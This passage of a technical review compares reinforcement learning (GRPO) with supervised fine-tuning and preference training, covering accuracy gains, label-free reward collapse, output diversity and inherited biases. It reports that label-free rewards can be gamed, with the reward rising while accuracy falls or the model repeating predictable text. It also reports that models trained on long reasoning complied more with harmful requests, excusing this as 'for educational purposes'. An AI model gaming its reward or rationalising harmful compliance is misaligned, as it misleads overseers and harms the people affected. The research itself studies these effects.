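| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | After GRPO (%) | Base with some GRPO tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
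| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

Training almost doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but the advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts. However, the base model may have caught up partly through lucky guesses rather than reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 1 − (999/1000)²⁵⁶, or about 23%, of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

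Zhang and colleagues generated text with the base model and compared its top-ranked next token with the trained model's at every step. They used the trained model's token wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. In their main test, this recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The two models differ at few positions, but an early difference can change all the text that follows. The experiment does not show that the base model could have produced those tokens alone, because the trained model supplied them.

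The training changed the model's writing style as well as its accuracy. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model used 3.2 and typically began with "Alright, I have this problem". Uses of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 per response, and responses became twice as long.

These easily noticed habits explain only a minority of the gain in accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Making it write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary wording changes.

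Factual questions provide clearer evidence of amplification. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Llama, OLMo and Qwen models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training, so the rewards could not have taught the models the answers. Accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, and by about 14 percentage points for OLMo and 13 for Qwen.

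Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions a model initially got wrong, training corrected about 84% of those whose right answer had appeared in more than half of the samples, but only 6 to 13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. The model may still have stored the right answer in the latter cases, because an answer with a probability of 0.5% has about a 53% chance of never appearing in 128 samples.

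Unlike recall, reasoning can combine familiar steps into a solution the model has never produced. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) creates new abilities by making the model better at small tasks it can already solve, until it can link them into longer chains.

Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a base model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve the problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate to 95% per step, the model would solve it in about 21% of attempts. Training would have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the full solution would be new in practice. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether "ability" refers to the steps or to the whole solution.

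The length of training may matter too. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Zhang and colleagues' result may not apply to long runs, because they used a checkpoint from step 460, whereas R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

He and colleagues show that majority-vote and confidence rewards tend to sharpen a model's existing beliefs, meaning that its likeliest answers become likelier still.

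Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 60% of attempts and 15 in the other 40%. Under a majority-vote reward, every 12 gets a reward of 1 and every 15 gets 0. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the share of 12s rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% over four rounds. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If 12 is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 96%, but if 15 is correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 4%.

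The general rule follows from the exact solution for RLHF in the previous section. If the majority answer has probability p and the penalty has strength β, the best possible model after one round gives it the probability

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

Real training moves only part of the way in each step. He et al. prove that p still approaches 1, as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step makes that answer more likely.

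Qwen3-1.7B-Base was also trained separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with rewards for confident responses. In 22 cases, the model became more confident, but whether its preferred answer was right or wrong did not change. Training changed a wrong answer to a right one in two cases and did the reverse in one.

If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, its accuracy could never exceed that of the base model's majority vote. But He and colleagues found a larger gain on AIME 2024. The majority answer among 1,024 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math 7B was right for 50.8% of problems. After majority-vote training on the same 30 problems, without their answers, the model was right in 68.1% of single attempts.

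The likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can change its answer to another. In a separate test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one problem at a time, on six problems for which its most confident response was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

### When training without an answer key collapses

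At first, a majority-vote reward can work as well as an answer key. He and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, one with each reward, and the two initially did about equally well on three tests. With majority voting, the reward then kept rising while accuracy fell, because more of the model's answers to the same problem matched but were wrong. Even the most stable settings the researchers found only delayed this collapse to about step 1,000.

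The symptoms of collapse depended on the formula for the reward.

| Reward | Behaviour as training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty (a strong preference for a few next tokens) | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Low average entropy (little uncertainty per token) | Responses became repetitive |

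If the reward is the probability of the whole response, the model learns to be brief, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. Rewarding the average over tokens removes this bias against length, but the model can then raise its score by repeating text that is easy to predict. Two developers could therefore both say they used reinforcement learning without labels and end up with models that have opposite faults.

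Collapse also depended on the amount of data, occurring when the model was trained on 512 or more problems but not on 32 or 128. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much, and they found that the model stayed closer to its starting point with small sets.

A reward can also come from a separate check instead of the model's confidence. In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target, He and colleagues had models judge whether their own solutions worked. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, and performance kept improving. Checking a sum is easier than finding one, so this reward can be more reliable than the model's first answer.

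### Why wrong or random rewards can help

He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's most common answer was wrong, then trained the model by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Almost every reward was for a wrong answer, yet the model improved on two mathematics contests that were not in its training data. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that even random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics, but did little for models from other families.

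A random reward is as likely to favour a wrong answer as a right one. Over many groups, every answer's average advantage under GRPO is zero, so the reward gives the model no information about mathematics. A consistent improvement must come from something else that training changes, such as how the model sets out its answers.

Contamination is another possible explanation. If a base model saw the test problems during pretraining, a small change in how it responds might be enough to make it reproduce the answers. He et al. mention this concern as a reason to compare several model families.

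Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on questions joined directly to their answers, because it does best without a template. Such training would give the model practice on the type of task used in the test, and Wang and Heckel found that this kind of practice explains much of the apparent gain from reasoning recipes. It would not prove that the test questions had leaked. To distinguish the effect of practice from that of leaked questions, a researcher could repeat the random-reward experiment on problems written after the base model's data was collected.

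Memorization seems a less likely explanation for the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured with correct rewards. Their Qwen3 model gained 13 points on AIME 2025 but only 8 on AIME 2022 and 5 on AIME 2023, although the older problems had been online longer. This is suggestive at best, because each year has only 30 problems and the contests differ in difficulty.

### The same procedure on different base models

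*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models. All ten became more accurate, and all but Qwen2.5-Math 7B began to write longer responses. The models' reasoning also developed in different ways during training.

This may be partly because base models start with different habits. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 3B with Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already verified its work and backtracked from dead ends far more often than Llama. During training, Qwen did both increasingly often and became much better at the task, while Llama still did little of either. GRPO can only strengthen a habit that appears in some of the model's successful attempts.

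Qwen and Llama differ in much more than these habits, so Liu and colleagues varied the pretraining of a single model, Llama 3.2 3B, and applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of it. The original barely improved. The two versions with further pretraining on mathematical text improved much more; one of them was also trained on mathematics questions joined to their solutions. All three have the same architecture, so the difference must come from the extra pretraining.

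He and colleagues compared models from both families using the same majority-vote procedure. They tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the reward an answer key would have given.

| Model | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pretraining only | Match fell to near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SFT on R1's data | Match stayed above 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining only | Collapsed by step 40 |
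| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 8B SFT | SFT on Tülu 3's data | Improved at first, then collapsed later than the base |

He and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to architecture, but this comparison cannot support that because the Llama models are more than five times as large as the Qwen models and the families had different pretraining data. The two Qwen models also differ in pretraining, because DeepSeek built its distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining.

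That extra mathematics may matter more than whether a model has had SFT. In a wider comparison, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B stayed stable although it was a base model. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, which had been post-trained, soon gave almost unanimous answers, as the ordinary base model did.

Models that took longer to collapse also generally gained more from ordinary RLVR with an answer key. Under the same settings, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Seven models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is, but the range shows that the time to collapse depends heavily on the starting model.

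Naming the training procedure therefore isn't enough to explain how a model behaves. An explanation of R1-Zero's self-checking, for example, also has to include how often DeepSeek-V3-Base already checked its work, and the rewards and length limits that DeepSeek chose.

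## Separating the training method from the training data

SFT and reinforcement learning use different algorithms and usually different training text. SFT usually trains a model on answers written by people or other models, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. If the resulting models behave differently, the cause could be the algorithm or the text. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by running both algorithms on the same problems, and by comparing models that went through the same training stages with different data.

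### Whether SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

The best-known claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues applied SFT and RL to a card game and navigation tasks. In the card game, players combine the numbers on their cards to reach 24. A model might learn the game with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then face a version where they are worth 11, 12 and 13. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on unfamiliar versions declined continuously with SFT.

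*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of this failure to prompts that never changed. A model that sees the same rules in every example can ignore them and still predict the answers. When the examples had varied instructions and included written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the study's decision-making tasks.

Huan and colleagues (2025) reported a similar contrast for mathematics. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used Huan's set of 47,000 problems to look for the cause in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained one copy of each base model with SFT and another with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1-Zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent on one mathematics test and two tests of other knowledge.

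| Model | MATH500 | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 26.0 | 78.5 | 20.1 |
| After SFT | 68.4 | 51.8 | 19.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 89.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 40.0 | 86.9 | 77.6 |
| After SFT | 69.2 | 79.4 | 30.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 90.7 | 76.1 |

Both methods taught the models mathematics, but SFT made both models worse at the other two tests. The 7B model's CommonsenseQA score hardly changed after reinforcement learning, so its advantage over the SFT version came from keeping the ability it already had. The 4B model's score improved, but its base version had scored no better than guessing among five options, so it may mainly have learned how to answer that type of question.

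Shi and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity using a sparse crosscoder. This is a small network that describes two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, it learns a vector w for each model, and a larger vector means that the feature contributes more to that model's activity. The score

‖w_tuned‖ / (‖w_base‖ + ‖w_tuned‖)

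is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and close to 1 if only the tuned model uses it. Most features scored about 0.5 after either method. SFT produced many features above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. SFT's most distinctive features also appeared early and stayed, whereas those of reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same pattern.

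To link features to behaviour, Shi and colleagues took questions that the reinforcement-learning copy answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the copy. Switching off 50 such features made the 4B reinforcement-learning copy fail 14 to 46% of these questions, depending on the test. Boosting them in the base model corrected 21 to 38% of its answers. But because the copy started with all of these questions right and the base model with all of them wrong, any disturbance could only lower the copy's score and raise the base model's. On a four-option question, a base model that swapped its wrong answer for another option at random would be right a third of the time. Shi and colleagues do not report what happens when they disturb the same number of randomly chosen features.

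The paper describes the training data as identical, but only the problems were the same. The SFT copies learned to imitate reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while the reinforcement-learning copies learned from their own attempts, with feedback only on the final answer. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT. These settings are normal for each method, so the result is relevant to how developers use them. It doesn't show that the algorithm alone creates the extra features, which could come from Qwen3-32B's reasoning or the higher learning rate.

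*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in five skills, including calculation, recalling facts and spotting a flawed argument. Reinforcement learning kept the skills of Qwen3 models fairly balanced, while SFT improved some and pushed others below the base model's level. This evidence is not fully independent, because the models also follow Huan and colleagues' set-up.

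After reinforcement learning, however, a model can keep most of its internal features and still come to rely on a smaller set of reasoning steps. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares the reasoning that models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write on mathematics and coding problems. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct wrong lines of reasoning, and SFT increased the number of distinct right ones. The study also mapped individual reasoning steps as a network and measured how sharply use drops from the most common steps to the rarer ones. Reinforcement learning made this drop about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT made it about a third as steep.

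### Why training on its own answers may change a model less

One proposed reason for the smaller changes under reinforcement learning is on-policy sampling, in which the model trains on text it has just written. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as one of several explanations researchers have offered.

Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of its attempts and by trial and error in 5%, and gets it wrong in the rest. One copy learns to give only its own correct answers, keeping the 4:1 ratio of algebra to trial and error. Another copy learns from a teacher that always uses trial and error. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, which the penalty in RLHF limits.

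| Model | Algebra, right | Trial and error, right | Wrong | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 80% | 20% | 0% | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 0% | 100% | 0% | log 20 ≈ 3.00 |

Both trained copies are always right, but the second has moved more than twice as far from the base model and has lost a method that worked. In general, if the base model is right with probability P, a model that is always right must have a divergence of at least −log P from the base model. It reaches that minimum only if it keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model.

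The same applies to tone and layout. If a teacher always opens with "Okay", SFT teaches the student to do the same, whether or not it helps. Reinforcement learning doesn't consistently encourage or discourage an opening that has no effect on the reward.

Real reinforcement learning doesn't preserve the proportions exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the range of openings was much narrower after GRPO. On-policy sampling is also possible without reinforcement learning, because a developer can run SFT on a model's own correct answers. The explanation is therefore partly about data, and researchers can test it by keeping SFT as the algorithm and changing where the answers come from.

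### SFT with better-matched data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average score on twelve other reasoning benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained fresh copies of the base model with SFT on one correct answer per problem. The answers came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the GRPO-trained model.

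Both SFT copies did worse than the GRPO copy on the twelve tests, but the one trained on the GRPO copy's answers did better than the one trained on the stronger model's. This fits the on-policy explanation, since the GRPO copy's writing should be closer to the base model's. However, a mixture with 30% of its answers from Qwen3-14B did better still, so closeness to the base model was not the only thing that mattered.

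The amount of data mattered too. GRPO had used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT had used one answer. Hou and colleagues increased the SFT data to about 39,000 examples, the number of correct attempts GRPO had produced, and SFT did almost as well as GRPO. They then added about 98,000 wrong attempts to match GRPO's total number of attempts, and SFT did as well as GRPO or better. When 90% of this larger set came from the GRPO copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT outperformed GRPO. Wrong attempts may help because they contain many correct steps.

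This is good evidence that much of the reported gap between the methods comes from the data. It is weaker evidence that SFT could replace reinforcement learning, because the most useful answers came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved.

Part of the gap may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO copy 45.7% and the copy trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the 1.1% score probably means that the model stopped giving answers in a format that could be scored. This test alone adds 3.7 points to the difference between the two copies' averages.

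Ren and colleagues kept SFT and varied almost everything else. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics examples with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they got the familiar result, with much higher mathematics scores and little gain, or a loss, on other tests. After eight passes, most of the other scores had recovered and risen above the base model's. Shi and colleagues stopped their SFT after one pass, so they may have measured their models during this dip.

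The choice of answers mattered at least as much as the length of training. In the table, the second, third and fourth rows use the same mathematics questions, and the last row uses the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. All scores are percentages for Qwen3 14B.

| SFT data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
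| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Model-written solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The coding score ranged from 20.4 to 55.1 with the same base model, algorithm and questions. Testing only the human-written solutions would have led to the conclusion that SFT damages other skills. The Countdown puzzles contain hardly any mathematical knowledge, so the model probably learned habits from them, such as checking its work and abandoning dead ends.

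The base model's strength also mattered. Trained on the same data, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less than the 14-billion-parameter model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse, and it continued to write very long responses.

Training on long reasoning also made models comply with more harmful requests, often after justifying it with phrases such as "for educational purposes". This kind of self-justification appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% in the base model. Both kinds of training used SFT, so the difference between them depended on what the examples contained.

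Ren and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO using the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Software can also affect comparisons between training methods. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes work which found that bugs in a training framework explained some reported improvements over the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

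### The same stages with different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared models that went through the same sequence of methods with different data. They studied output diversity, or how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. They tested the Olmo 3 7B base model and twelve other checkpoints from three lineages.

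| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Starting point | Base model | Think after SFT | Base model |
| SFT examples | About 2.3 million | About 2.2 million | None |
| SFT answers | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | Several sources, including three GPT models, without reasoning | None |
| DPO pairs | About 200,000 | About 260,000 | None |
| Last stage | RLVR | RLVR | RLVR only |

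Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning and turned each final answer into an embedding e. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where K is 16 and the sum covers all 120 pairs. D is 0 if all the embeddings are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. On average, it fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for Instruct.

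The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, and RLVR increased diversity slightly in one and reduced it in the other, so neither method had a fixed effect. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when diversity disappears. They say Think lost most of its diversity early because only two related teachers wrote its SFT answers. Both lineages still ended with about the same diversity.

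These results seem to conflict with *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, which found that SFT added variety. But that study examined lines of reasoning, while Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers. A model could reason in many ways and still express its conclusion in similar words.

### What the diversity measure captures

Embeddings detect some kinds of variety well. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results on sets of five human-written texts, which were either five different continuations or five paraphrases of one continuation. On the largest collection, a related embedding measure distinguished the two kinds of set with 83 to 90% accuracy, depending on the task.

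Their own measure uses no embeddings. It gives a separate base model several responses to a prompt, and the score is high if the model still assigns a low probability to the last one, with a reduction for implausible text. For an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, the average score on one set of prompts fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. The largest fall again came with SFT, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of embeddings. But it may partly reflect a change of format, because the base model received plain prompts and the others received chat prompts.

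Semantic diversity is a less useful measure for opinions, because "the town should ban cars" and "the town should not ban cars" can have similar embeddings. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Think's semantic diversity fell by 78%, but its answers still disagreed with one another slightly more than they agreed, according to a classifier that detects contradictions. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the disagreements were different points of view or incoherence.

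A model's outputs can also become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. For stories, Think's score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Diversity can fall because a model gives fewer wrong answers, which is not a loss. If a base model gives nine different wrong answers and one right one, training it to be right every time will make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers only. If that falls too, training has also narrowed the range of correct answers.

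The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of fall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (coding) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
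| HumanEval (coding) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all of the fall on IFEval came from a narrower range of good answers, while most of the fall on HumanEval came from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat different shares for narrowing: 83% on IFEval, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure differs most, so the amount of narrowing there is uncertain.

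The HumanEval result is also less reliable than it looks. Even with 16 attempts, the base model solved only 14% of the problems, or about 23 of 164. The diversity of its correct answers was therefore measured on only a few problems, probably easy ones, while Instruct's was measured on almost the whole test.

### Whether the data caused the difference

Karouzos and colleagues did not train these models, so they could not assign data to them at random. Think's SFT data differed from Instruct's in its teachers, its tasks and whether it included reasoning. Any of these could explain the different losses. A cleaner test of the effect of the number of teachers would train two copies of the base model on equally many answers to the same prompts, with two teachers writing one set and ten writing the other.

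The starting points also differed. Instruct's SFT began from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. After Instruct's SFT, the loss relative to the base model was 38%, so this step raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. That is strong evidence against the idea that SFT always reduces diversity. It also means that the two SFT figures don't compare the effects of two datasets on the same starting model, because Instruct was trained on both.

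Think had less diversity left than Instruct when DPO began (38 points compared with 62), so it had less to lose. This explains only part of the difference in their losses, because DPO also removed a smaller share of Think's remaining diversity, about 11% (4 points) compared with 37% (23 points) for Instruct. The two models also used different DPO data, so the rest of the difference could come from the preference pairs or from the models trained on them.

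To test whether written reasoning itself limits diversity, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without it. They say that diversity never recovered, and it changed little on most tasks, but it rose considerably on all three summarisation tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, compared with 0.353 for the base model. The summaries also became worse, so some of the extra variety may be error. The training data may well have built most of the loss of diversity into the model's weights, but the output format still matters for some tasks.

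RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity whatever algorithm is used. The RL-Zero models had far less training of any kind than the other lineages. Four of the six used about 105,000 prompts each, while the other lineages used millions of SFT examples. Most of the six also learned little, solving 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

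One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model. Its answers overall were about as varied as the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its correct programs were less varied than Instruct's (0.071 against 0.091). So, at least on this test, reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO can produce correct answers that are no more varied than those from the full recipe.

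## Recipe against base model: two experiments that point in different directions

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's training and kept its base the same. To learn which of the two has more influence on behaviour, researchers need to change each and compare the effects. Two teams have tried this, and the titles of their papers seem to give opposite answers.

### Two base models and two instruction datasets

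In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky ran a cross-tuning experiment with the same layout as the invented two-by-two table of hedging rates. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 contains multi-turn conversations, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-question format. They trained each combination with three random seeds, producing twelve models.

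They measured 32 cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have documented in people. Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that should trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In the second prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction typical of people, a negative score means they shifted the other way, and zero means no systematic change.

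The table gives the average score over three seeds for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (the wording changes the choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion (losses weigh more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
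| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The framing effect and belief bias depended almost entirely on the base model. Loss aversion depended on the dataset, since both base models scored higher with Tulu-2 than with Flan. The endowment effect depended on the combination of base model and dataset, because Tulu-2 gave a lower score than Flan on OLMo and a higher one on T5.

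Belief bias was one reason for choosing these models. The developers' fine-tuned versions had scored −0.32 (OLMo) and 0.50 (T5), and either the base models or the datasets could have explained the difference. Swapping the datasets did not change the sign of either model's score. Before fine-tuning, the base models had scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. The bias therefore emerged during fine-tuning, and the base model seems to have determined its direction.

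### The clustering test

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 bias scores as a vector. Models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. They then tested whether labelling the models by base model or by instruction data grouped the vectors better.

One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a model's average distance is a from the models with the same label and b from those with the other label, its silhouette is

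(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap completely. The researchers also built a longer vector with 6,000 scores, covering 200 scenarios for each of 30 of the biases. For comparison, they used K-means, an algorithm that looks for two groups without labels.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
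|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by instruction data, both with 32 scores and with 6,000. K-means clustering produced nearly the same groups as the base models without using any labels. Grouping by instruction data was significantly better than chance with 6,000 scores but not with 32. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data makes only minor adjustments.

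A silhouette of 0.104 still means the groups overlap heavily. Two models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, about 11% closer than two models with different bases (1.33). Sharing instruction data brought models about 4% closer.

### How much the random seed mattered

The scores for individual seeds, which Itzhak and colleagues also published, allow a rough breakdown of the variation among the twelve models. Added up over all 32 biases, it comes to:

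| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 56% |
| Base model | 20% |
| Instruction data | 13% |
| Interaction of base and data | 11% |

Chance alone would give each of the last three sources about 7%, because random differences between seeds do not cancel exactly in the averages. Subtracting that leaves about 13% for the base, 6% for the data and 4% for their interaction. The base still has about twice the influence of the data, but retraining the same combination with another seed changed the biases more than either did. Averaging over seeds was therefore essential, but three seeds are few for differences this noisy.

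The base model's lead also depends heavily on the framing effect and belief bias, which make up about two-fifths of the variation it accounts for. Across the other 30 biases, the instruction data accounts for slightly more variation than the base model does. But leaving out the two biases that show the base model's influence most clearly is a harsh test, and the base model also leads in the 6,000-score analysis, which doesn't include belief bias.

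### What "pretraining" covers in this experiment

The effect credited to pretraining also includes the effects of other differences between OLMo and T5. T5 is larger, and it uses separate parts of the network to read the prompt and write the answer, whereas OLMo uses one network for both. OLMo was also fine-tuned for about 5,500 steps in batches of 128 examples, and T5 for about 16,000 steps in batches of 64.

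To save computation, the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning would. On MMLU, their models achieved at least 85% of the improvement of the developers' versions. The biases matched less well. The correlation between the developers' versions and the averages over seeds was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For in-group bias, the original Flan-T5 scored 0.90, while the researchers' three versions scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

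Itzhak and colleagues also tested six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. These models also grouped by base model, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all three Mistral versions came from one source and the Llama versions from two others, so differences in how the teams trained them could look like differences between base models.

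All these comparisons concern instruction data. They can't show whether preference optimisation or reinforcement learning would have changed the biases more.

### Base models and preference training

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added preference training to a similar design. They used all eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO).

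The models had to choose what a person would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. From their choices, the researchers estimated the weights ω in a model of polite speech,

U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre,

where the three terms represent being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have the right balance of honesty and kindness. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did in every combination. UltraFeedback raised this weight more than HH-RLHF for both models, but did not remove the difference between them. The choice of algorithm mattered little for most measures. One exception was the balance that a speaker wants to project, which ended up at a similar value in all four PPO runs but not in the DPO runs.

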